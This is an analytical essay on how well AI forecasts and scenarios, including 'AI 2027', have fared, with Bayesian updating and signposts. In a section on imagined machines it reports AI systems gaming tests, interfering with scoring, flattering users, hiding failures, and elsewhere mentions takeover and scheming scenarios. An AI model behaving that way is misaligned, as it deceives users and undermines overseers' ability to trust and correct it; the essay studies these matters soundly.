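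Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, picked 35 claims from the scenario's sections for 2022 to 2024 and graded 19 as fully right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. (The summary row lists 8 and 6 for the last two categories, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share of claims graded fully right fell each year, from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Claims about technology seemed to be more accurate than claims about society, and Kokotajlo tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do.

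A score of 19 out of 35 could be excellent or mediocre depending on how hard the claims were, so Spicer also rated their difficulty, from 1 for what people generally knew already to 5 for a prediction with no trend behind it. One of Kokotajlo's most impressive correct predictions was that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. His prediction that "the hype is building" must have been one of the easiest. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so another grader could easily grade several claims differently.

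The gradings also leave out the boldest part of the forecast. Kokotajlo later commented that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over the world that year, and that he stopped because he found the takeover difficult to write. He worried that readers who expected advanced AI to take decades had agreed with the published years without noticing where they led. His good record up to 2026 is evidence of his skill as a forecaster, but it doesn't test the predicted step from useful assistants to takeover.

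### *AI 2027*, graded twice

Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numbers in *AI 2027* so that they could check it later. In February 2026 they published the first year's results in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They expressed most results as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's value reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

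Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the story predicted, but this varied widely by area. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the story had AI going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The story had a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while its authors estimated that the real lead was two months at most. They thought most of their descriptions of AI agents were accurate, including that the agents would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice.

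The 65% depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The forecasters preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which gave them a lower score. That choice is reassuring because they were grading their own predictions, and they also published the spreadsheet.

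In August 2026 they graded the story again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70% to 90%. The two grades are not directly comparable, because the graders had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Those included the big miss on SWE-bench, so dropping them may explain part of the improvement. The graders also had to decide how to treat AI's effect on the speed of research, because they had lowered their estimate of its starting point. One of them explained in a reply on the website Second Thoughts that the very low score on this measure came mostly from that revision, not from slow growth since.

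The authors thought the story's account of early 2026, when AI automates much of coding, was very accurate. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts enormous effort into getting computing power, but the authors saw no sign of this. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against organized criminals by then, but doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was that secure. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change, though they believe people pay more attention to AI than a year earlier.

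These results are good for a story that most readers found extreme. But they don't test the events that made it famous, an intelligence explosion and a loss of human control, which come later in the plot. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* also pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model shares its developers' goals until something goes seriously wrong. AI systems could match the story's benchmark scores for years without showing whether it was right about their motives.

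### How much should one good record count?

People remember *What 2026 looks like* because it did well. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on writing future histories of AI, and hardly anyone discusses what other people wrote in the same years. Suppose 100 people each publish a detailed five-year story, and each has a 3% chance of looking impressively accurate by luck. The chance that at least one of them will is

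$$1-0.97^{100}\approx 95\%$$

and that is the story everyone will read afterward.

Less famous forecasts have more mixed records. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) reviews its writer's year-by-year timeline and concludes that much of it failed, though more came true than expected. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following year in each edition. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 (48%) came fully true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Kokotajlo got 54% of Spicer's list fully right at up to three years, but the comparison is rough because the two lists may not be equally difficult.

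*AI 2027* is better evidence than the 2021 story in one respect. People were already paying attention to Kokotajlo's forecasts when it came out, so luck in the first story couldn't help him with the second. But it is only one more case, and it predicted fast progress, as did other forecasts that have done reasonably well. One of these, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) graded the essay's main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. When progress is fast, everyone who predicted it seems to have good judgment. We would learn more from a period in which progress slowed and some of these forecasters had predicted the slowdown.

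Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his first story should raise people's trust in *AI 2027*. He said it should count for something but not infinitely much, because *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological transitions, and each transition is another chance to be wrong. That seems about right. A reader who gave his forecasts no weight in 2021 has reason to give them some now, but the argument for each transition still needs examining.

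### What the persuasion tournament got wrong

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions, 38 of which have known outcomes. Both groups did badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
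|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition math problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82 when these forecasts are scored as answers to four yes-or-no questions, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. But the four outcomes aren't independent, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which raised all four results.

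Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, but the superforecasters were less wrong. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' habit of expecting little change made them more accurate here but less accurate about AI, so anyone choosing between the two groups has to guess whether progress on the next question will be slow, as it was with hydrogen, or fast, as it was with the Olympiad.

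Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also did at least as well as individual forecasters. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the group's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It was slightly better than the no-change rule but was not better than extending the trend.

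The people who were most accurate on the resolved questions didn't agree about extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between accuracy on those questions and opinions about long-term risks. So neither the superforecasters' failure on the math questions nor their success on hydrogen is a good reason to dismiss or accept their low estimate of extinction.

### Almost everyone expected too little

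More recent forecasts erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (LEAP), found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

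Several of the panel's questions now have answers, or nearly do. Most panelists expected the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue, projecting $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

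Todd predicted faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but actual progress was faster still. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with known answers, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about midway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps. When a score goes from 2% to 4%, a person may expect about two more points next time, but scores on a new test often double, and the same amount of progress later takes the score from 10% to 20%.

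Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction pure fantasy.

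The Millennium question also shows how much a score depends on the deadline. In late 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. That forecast has a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is good. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which has a very poor score of 0.86. Yet the two opinions were not very different. If the chance was the same every year, the expert's 60% by 2040 implied only about 13% by the end of 2027. The panel's median scores much better mostly because its deadline was 13 years later.

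Some forecasts were correct or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of forecasts for the year ahead. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by half. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it, but correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

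The company leaders' good record partly reflects inside knowledge, since a chief executive who predicts what AI will do in six months has usually seen the next model already. Their longer-term forecasts have been less accurate. Kokotajlo told Collier that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, among others, had expected artificial general intelligence by now.

A single wrong number can make a mathematical model of AI progress fail. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of researcher Ajeya Cotra's timelines model, which was among the most influential for years. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra had based the 30% mainly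 on a study of an easy task, for which researchers had already found most of the improvements, and had said this estimate was the least certain part of the model.

### The older record

Many early forecasters overestimated how fast AI would progress, whereas today's forecasters are underestimating it. Some of the field's pioneers thought machines would match people within a few decades, and those deadlines passed long ago. Among the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, those of experts resembled those of non-experts, and recent ones resembled earlier ones that had already failed.

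That result reflects very badly on expertise, but it covers only predictions about general intelligence, usually decades ahead, by people who seldom got feedback. Questions about next year's benchmark scores are much closer to what experts know, and on those AI experts have beaten superforecasters, though both groups underestimated the pace of progress. The history therefore doesn't support a simple correction, such as adding ten years to every date. Applying that rule in 2022 would have made nearly all of the forecasts in the table above worse.

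### Training people in scenarios or in probability

Comparing a famous story with a famous survey can't show which method is better, because different people made them and answered different questions. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, came closest to a fair test. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to short training in probability, short training in scenarios, or no training. Everyone then forecast the same political and economic events.

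The probability training taught one group to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. The scenario training taught another group to imagine more possible futures, to use decision trees, and to make sure the probabilities of competing outcomes added up to 100%. Both groups had lower (better) Brier scores on average than people with no training, and the probability group did better than the scenario group.

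This is good evidence that thinking about frequencies helps more than thinking about stories when estimating the probability of an event in the next month or year. It is much weaker evidence about advanced AI, because most of the questions closed within a year and many had useful precedents, such as earlier elections or ceasefires. The scenario training was also very different from a year's work on *AI 2027*. It taught individuals a way of thinking, and the organizers scored them only on their probabilities. Scenarios may be most useful for noticing questions that nobody has asked, but this experiment couldn't have detected that because the organizers supplied all the questions.

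Very few researchers have scored forecasts made decades ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) did so in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, using judgments that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy on borders also fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead.

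So expertise can still help with forecasts 25 years ahead. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely. A forecaster who said in 1997 that most borders would stay the same was bound to do fairly well. AI is much harder to forecast because its abilities have changed a great deal within single years. Nobody has yet scored a large set of 25-year forecasts about anything that changes so fast.

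### Have the imagined machines appeared?

Thought experiments don't give dates or probabilities, so the best available check is whether real systems have begun to behave like the imagined ones. One common prediction is that a machine will satisfy its designers' measure of success but not the purpose behind it. Kokotajlo's 2021 story includes a mild example, in which a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations and it starts stalling. In *AI 2027*, an AI hides evidence that it failed at a task so that people will rate it more highly.

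Behavior of this general kind appeared in 2025 and 2026, disproving any claim that a capable machine would never act this way. Developers and outside testers reported systems that exploited flaws in a test or interfered with its scoring instead of doing the work. Chatbots also flattered their users, who tend to reward flattery with good ratings.

But it's much weaker evidence than a scored forecast. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance of happening by a certain date has said how surprised we should be if it doesn't happen. Nobody who wrote about the paperclip thought experiment said how often systems would game their tests, or by when. If systems hadn't been doing this in 2025, supporters would have said that they were still too weak, and the argument would not have lost any support.

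The observation may also fit rival views almost as well. Suppose a reader is undecided between two theories. One is that AI systems will increasingly pursue fixed goals of their own. The other is that they are just products of sloppy training, which better tests will fix. The reader expects to see some gaming of measures with a probability of 95% under the first theory and 80% under the second. After seeing it, the probability of the first theory should be

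$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.80}\approx 54\%$$

which is barely more than the original 50%. An observation that the two theories disagreed about would move the reader much further. For instance, the gaming might persist after developers repaired the tests, or the systems might start to protect their goals from being changed.

Researchers who look for a behavior can also create it. In a scene set in 2025, Kokotajlo's story has safety researchers set up situations that tempt AIs to do something treacherous. Some of the AIs press a "kill all humans" button, but people can get them to do almost anything else too, such as declare a particular religion true, so the results are confusing and few people are shocked. Collier thinks this is much like what happened. Kokotajlo later tried the religion example on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. Alarming behavior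 in a test means more if the same pressure doesn't also produce every other kind of behavior.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts about AI, unlike weather forecasts, can affect the outcome, which can make accuracy scores misleading. Suppose a panel gives a 40% chance of a major AI-run attack on a country's power grid within two years. Alarmed officials strengthen the grid, which cuts the real chance to 10%, and no attack happens. The panel gets a Brier score of 0.16, while a rival who had said 10% gets a much better score of 0.01, even though the panel may have been right about the danger and may have helped to prevent it.

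A forecast can also help to make itself true. If investors believe a chief executive who says that AI will soon do most office work, they may pay for the data centers that make it possible. With AI, this can also happen in an unusual way, because developers train models on text from the internet. Kokotajlo told Collier that people coax chatbots into talking about their feelings and post the conversations online, and that those posts then enter the training data for later models. Stories about scheming machines could have a similar effect. If a future AI schemed just as a well-known scenario described, it would be hard to know whether the author had foreseen the behavior or the AI had learned it from the scenario.

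Forecasters can deal with part of the problem by stating their assumptions. Until the summer of 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, but some members had assumed the opposite. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they settled on forecasting what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a treaty that delays AI by five years would no longer make their dates wrong.

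It would also make those dates impossible to score, because the condition would never have come true. Smaller slowdowns would cause arguments. If a company delays a training run by two months and the milestone arrives a year late, the forecasters could blame the company's delay for more of that year than it caused. They can limit such excuses by publishing two probabilities in advance, one that assumes the condition holds and one that doesn't, along with a rule for what counts as a slowdown. The second probability can always be scored, and the gap between the two shows how much of a reaction they expected.

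## How does each method change when evidence arrives?

People still use forecasts, scenarios and arguments about AI long after they are written, and new evidence arrives in the meantime. To revise any of them well, people need to know how much each piece of evidence should count. For probabilities, the standard answer is Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory.

### From one in five to one in two

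Suppose a reader is weighing two accounts of AI progress. In the first, AI is starting to speed up its own development, so progress will get faster every year. In the second, shortages of computing power will hold progress to its present pace. The reader gives the first a 20% chance and the second 80%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then an outside evaluator reports that progress at a leading company has doubled in speed. The reader had thought such a report 60% likely within the year if the first account was right, and 15% likely if the second was, since the evaluator could be mistaken or the company could have had one lucky breakthrough.

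The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of those two percentages:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.60}{0.15}=\frac{1}{4}\times 4=1$$

Odds of 1 to 1 mean that each account now has a 50% chance of being right. The odds change only according to how much more likely the evidence is under one account than the other, so a dramatic report that was 90% likely under both shouldn't change them. A second report based on the same company data shouldn't multiply the odds by four again, because it adds little new information.

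A year without such a report is also evidence. The likelihood ratio is then 0.40 to 0.85, and the probability of the first account falls from 20% to about 10.5%. Beforehand, the reader should put the chance of a report at 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 24%. The probability of the first account therefore has a 24% chance of rising to 50% and a 76% chance of falling to about 10.5%, which averages to the original 20%. Someone who expects the news, on average, to raise their probability should raise it now.

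Forecasters don't always update fully on the evidence they already have. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo mentioned some private information and wrote that he expected to move his forecast dates somewhat earlier once he knew more. By Bayes' rule, he should have moved them already, unless he also saw a small chance of news that would push them much later.

### What experts do when they are surprised

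Philip Tetlock compared how much political experts changed their beliefs after a surprise with how much their own stated odds required. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the foxes, who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% of the required distance. The hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, moved about 19%, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. At those rates, a fox who should move from 20% to 50% after the evaluator's report would move only to about 38%, and a hedgehog to about 26%.

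Excuses seem to be part of the reason. Experts often said their prediction had nearly come true, so the miss shouldn't count against them, but almost none made the same allowance for their rivals. Others said the questions hadn't covered a long enough period. Both excuses are easy to make about AI, because a forecaster can always describe a missed date as a short delay.

Most of the experts also estimated the chance of an event as if their own view of the world were certain to be right. A reader who favors the computing-shortage account and makes the same mistake would put the chance of the evaluator's report at 15% instead of 24%.

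### When a group's date moves

A group's median forecast can move without anyone changing their mind, if different people answer or the question changes. In the AI Impacts survey, the year by which the group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. The definition of HLMI stayed the same, but the sample was new, which could explain part of the 13-year shift. However, most of the respondent traits that AI Impacts checked had little connection with HLMI dates, and ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, so most of the shift is more likely to reflect a change in researchers' views.

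Dates on the forecasting site Metaculus are harder to interpret. Anyone can join, so its forecasters have changed over the years, and it has separate questions about weaker and stronger forms of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues report that its AGI forecasts went from about 50 years away, or around 2070, to about five years from 2025, or around 2030. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update put the site's median at February 2033 that September. That date is later than 2030, but the two figures may come from different questions.

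The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the cleanest evidence of how forecasts change because the same people answer again. In June 2026 the institute published new answers to a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists used forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

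These people changed their minds, though not by much. Individual answers moved more than the averages did, with 15% rising and 11% falling by more than a point. Some of that movement is probably due to people answering a vague question twice. The institute compared only this question with earlier answers, so the AGI medians from the same wave don't show whether anyone's forecast dates moved earlier or later.

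New evidence can also make a forecast outdated while the organizers are still collecting responses. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Todd found that most forecasts over 18 months underestimated progress, which is what we'd expect from people who update too little, as Tetlock's experts did. But a single surprise, the faster progress since 2024, could have made many forecasts wrong at once, so the finding doesn't prove that forecasters update too little. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought many of the people who moved their dates after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic were correcting an earlier failure to update, because the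 companies had been describing much the same pace for months.

### Later, then earlier

Few forecasters have published as full a record of how their views changed as Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) goes back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070. During 2020, his median moved from about 2050 to 2030. Lifland's forecast was still 2060 in 2021, partly because he believed that people who work on AI safety lean toward early dates. He moved it to 2050 in 2022 after badly underestimating AI's scores on two tests.

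The table shows their medians since *AI 2027* appeared. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The models published with the story, plus judgment |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and signs that AI was slowing some programmers down |
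| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | A rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Two new ways to extrapolate |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | Same | METR's findings about Anthropic |

The winter revision came more from corrections to the model than from new evidence. With Lifland's estimates, the rebuilt model's central date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the old one's. About two of those years came from giving AI a smaller role in speeding up research before it can do all the coding, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need, and another from slower expected growth in computing power and staff. Revised estimates of other inputs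 made up the rest. Only about seven months of the total delay came from AI's measured task length growing more slowly than the old model predicted. Bayes' rule doesn't cover learning from corrections like these, since it assumes that forecasters have already worked out what their assumptions imply.

Several newspapers made the revision look much larger than it was. They compared the authors' earlier most likely year, 2027, with a date that the new model produced from Lifland's estimates, and some attributed that date to Kokotajlo.

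Three months later, the dates moved the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

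Opus 4.6 therefore counted twice, once as a point on the faster trend and once as a reason to lower the bar. That is fair if the model was better at real work than you would expect from its task length. If both changes came from the same good performance, he adjusted too much.

In August the AI Futures Project added two more ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. Both methods gave dates similar to those from the task-length method, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

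### The surprise in November

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November was below 4% under their model, even with Kokotajlo's estimates, the most aggressive in the group.

They then applied Bayes' rule by simulation. Their model draws its uncertain inputs at random and simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those that matched METR's estimate. In these futures, the median date for AI that can replace a company's entire research staff was February 2027, just three months away. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Requiring the simulated futures to also match a lower estimate for May 2026 moved the model's date later.

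Filtering can only choose among futures the model can produce, and a result that the model had given less than a 4% chance is a reason to suspect the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. METR's figure was also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a filter set near the bottom of that range would presumably have kept more of the slow futures.

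The surprise was in AI's effect on research before full automation, which the winter revisions had played down. After the February grading of *AI 2027*, a critic on Second Thoughts called this effect the most important part of the forecast and pointed out that it had reached only 17% of the predicted level. By November, on METR's figures, it was five months ahead of the scenario. This suggests that the authors corrected too far, or that outsiders' estimates of the speed-up had been poor until METR gained access to a company, though it doesn't vindicate the original model, which had real faults.

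### Why the story stayed the same

Kokotajlo and colleagues left the plot of *AI 2027* alone while their median forecasts moved back and forth, adding only a note about its dates. Changing 2027 to 2030 in a spreadsheet takes a moment, but in a story every later event depends on the earlier ones. A crisis that moves from late 2027 to late 2030 happens under a different US president and involves companies with three more years of chips. If rivals have caught up by then, the leader can no longer risk the decisions that drove the original plot. The writers would have to work out each consequence again, and by the time they finished, their medians might have moved back.

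Writing scenarios can delay forecast updates. The AI Futures Project's second-quarter update for 2026 did not come out until mid-August, partly because the team had been rushing to finish *AI 2040: Plan A*, which had taken up most of its time for a year. In that scenario, the US and China make their deal in 2029. Four months after publication, the team expected AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027, so a real deal in 2029 might come too late. *Plan A* is a recommendation, so the new dates don't refute it, but a government that wanted to follow it would need an earlier schedule.

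Other kinds of scenario are easier to revise. A team that used cross-impact balance can change one score and rerun the computer search for consistent combinations, though it still has to rewrite the stories. The OECD team could replace the scenario in which progress stalls, which was already out of date when it was published, and leave the other three mostly as they are.

One advantage of a fixed story is that people can measure events against it. Kokotajlo's procedure is to write a detailed path, wait, check whether events are still roughly on it, and then estimate how fast they are moving along it. In August he and his colleagues put progress at about 75% of the story's pace, which would bring an automated coder in mid-2027. At 60%, the coder would arrive in early 2028. They could not have made this comparison if they had rewritten the story every time their medians moved.

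### Signposts

Scenario teams can also give readers signposts to watch for. A signpost is an observable event that is much more likely in one scenario than in another. Naming it in advance matters because almost any event can seem to support a favorite story afterward.

Kokotajlo published a short list with the December 2025 model. If AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, he would take it as evidence for earlier dates, and if it only doubled or grew less, as evidence for later ones. He also wanted better data on how much AI speeds up programmers. By August he was ready to put numbers on this. He estimated that programmers at leading companies were working 2 times as fast with AI, that the gain (the multiple minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to about 20 times. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19:

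$$\log_2 19\approx 4.2\text{ doublings},\qquad 4.2\times 5\approx 21\text{ months}$$

The same estimates imply 3 times by January 2027 and 5 times by June. Anyone with a good measurement in January can check the forecast more than a year before its final date.

A signpost can change one person's forecast more than another's. When METR's small panel assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects, the superforecasters more than doubled their probability of a sharp acceleration, while the specialists barely changed theirs. The specialists may already have expected AI to pass that test. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that people can expect late dates because they distrust benchmarks, not because they expect low scores. A record score would not help settle their disagreement with someone who expects early dates. A better signpost for them would be whether companies hand over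 whole projects to the system that got the score.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments to rethink plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late. The first is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the second is AI that automates more than half of AI research. At Anthropic, AI's share of the work went from 1% to 26% in five months, so officials who check once a year could notice the second trigger many months late. Sarma and colleagues also say that workforce policy can respond to job losses as they show up in the data, but safety measures should follow what AI can do.

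Signposts become less useful over time, however. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. METR's task-length measure gets much more expensive as the tasks get longer, because people have to do them too, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have given up on it by 2027. Observers would most need the measure around then, to tell steady growth from runaway growth.

### What could count against a thought experiment?

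Evidence can show that real machines don't fit the premises of an argument of the form "if a machine were like this, that would follow," but it can't refute the argument if the reasoning is valid. Critics can also find a flaw in the reasoning, as happened with Archytas's argument about the edge of the universe. In the paperclip argument, the premise most open to challenge is that the machine is completely single-minded. If researchers tested many capable agents and almost never saw one seize resources, the argument would still be valid but would matter much less.

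Supporters can protect a premise from evidence by leaving it vague. "There will be AI that designs better AI" can still be true however many years pass without such an AI. Adding a date, or saying what we should see beforehand, turns the premise into a forecast that can be proved wrong.

Researchers can sometimes replace a premise with a measurement. People used to argue in essays about whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion, with Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing for a fast takeoff and the AI researcher Paul Christiano for a slow one. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model expresses much of the dispute as a ratio, *b*, which is the time each doubling of AI's boost to research takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. This ratio applies once AI does all the research and only its judgment about experiments is improving. The AI Futures Project estimates *b*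 from how much better the best human researchers are than typical ones at choosing experiments, how fast AI improves at this, and how fast new ideas get harder to find.

If the first doubling takes six months, the number of months needed for five doublings is

$$6\,(1+b+b^2+b^3+b^4)$$

With *b* at 0.7, roughly the value in the model behind *AI 2027*, this comes to about 17 months. With *b* at 1.2, the middle estimate in the new model, it comes to about 45 months, and each doubling is slower than the last. The new model still gave a 38% chance that *b* was below 1, and a growing supply of computing power could speed up progress whatever the value of *b*. The authors had assumed an explosion driven by better research judgment, and they came to think it somewhat less likely than not. This change did not require either side of the old debate to concede.

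In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research judgment improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale because of early results from P-Zero Research's test of that judgment. Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher. But such tests measure AI that still works alongside people, while *b* describes what happens after AI has replaced them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had expected little evidence about takeoff to arrive within a year and thought arguments over how to build the model mattered more. METR's report came 11 months later and led everyone to change their dates, but it too described a company where people still supervised the work.

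## Can the methods be combined, and should scenarios carry probabilities?

The most obvious way to combine scenarios with forecasts is to give each scenario a probability. Teams that follow intuitive logics, the workshop method of writing a few contrasting stories, usually refuse because they want people to prepare for several futures and think arguing over the odds distracts from that. Critics reply that readers who aren't given probabilities will make up their own, often badly. Climate researchers had this argument in public in 2001, and AI scenario writers now face the same choice.

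### Forty scenarios and no odds

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The report recommends using scenarios for systems that are inherently unpredictable or scientifically very uncertain, and it gives none of the 40 a probability. In one of the main scenarios the world emits about 30 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100, and in another it emits 5.2 billion.

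Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. The organizers called the six main scenarios "equally sound" but denied that this meant equally likely.

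Other researchers still needed probabilities, so many invented them. Some derived them by counting scenarios, and others by treating every value in the range as equally likely. One group projecting future warming gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight, although a type of future doesn't become more likely because modelers have written more versions of it.

*Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, discusses the objections to probabilities in detail. One is that a story about a highly globalized world, for example, has no clear boundaries, so nobody can tell which futures its probability would cover. Writers can partly solve this by treating each story as a range of similar futures, and by using terms such as "more likely" where the boundaries are vague. Another objection is that a published probability could change people's behavior and so prove itself wrong.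 But a scenario without a probability could have the same effect, since including it implies that it might happen.

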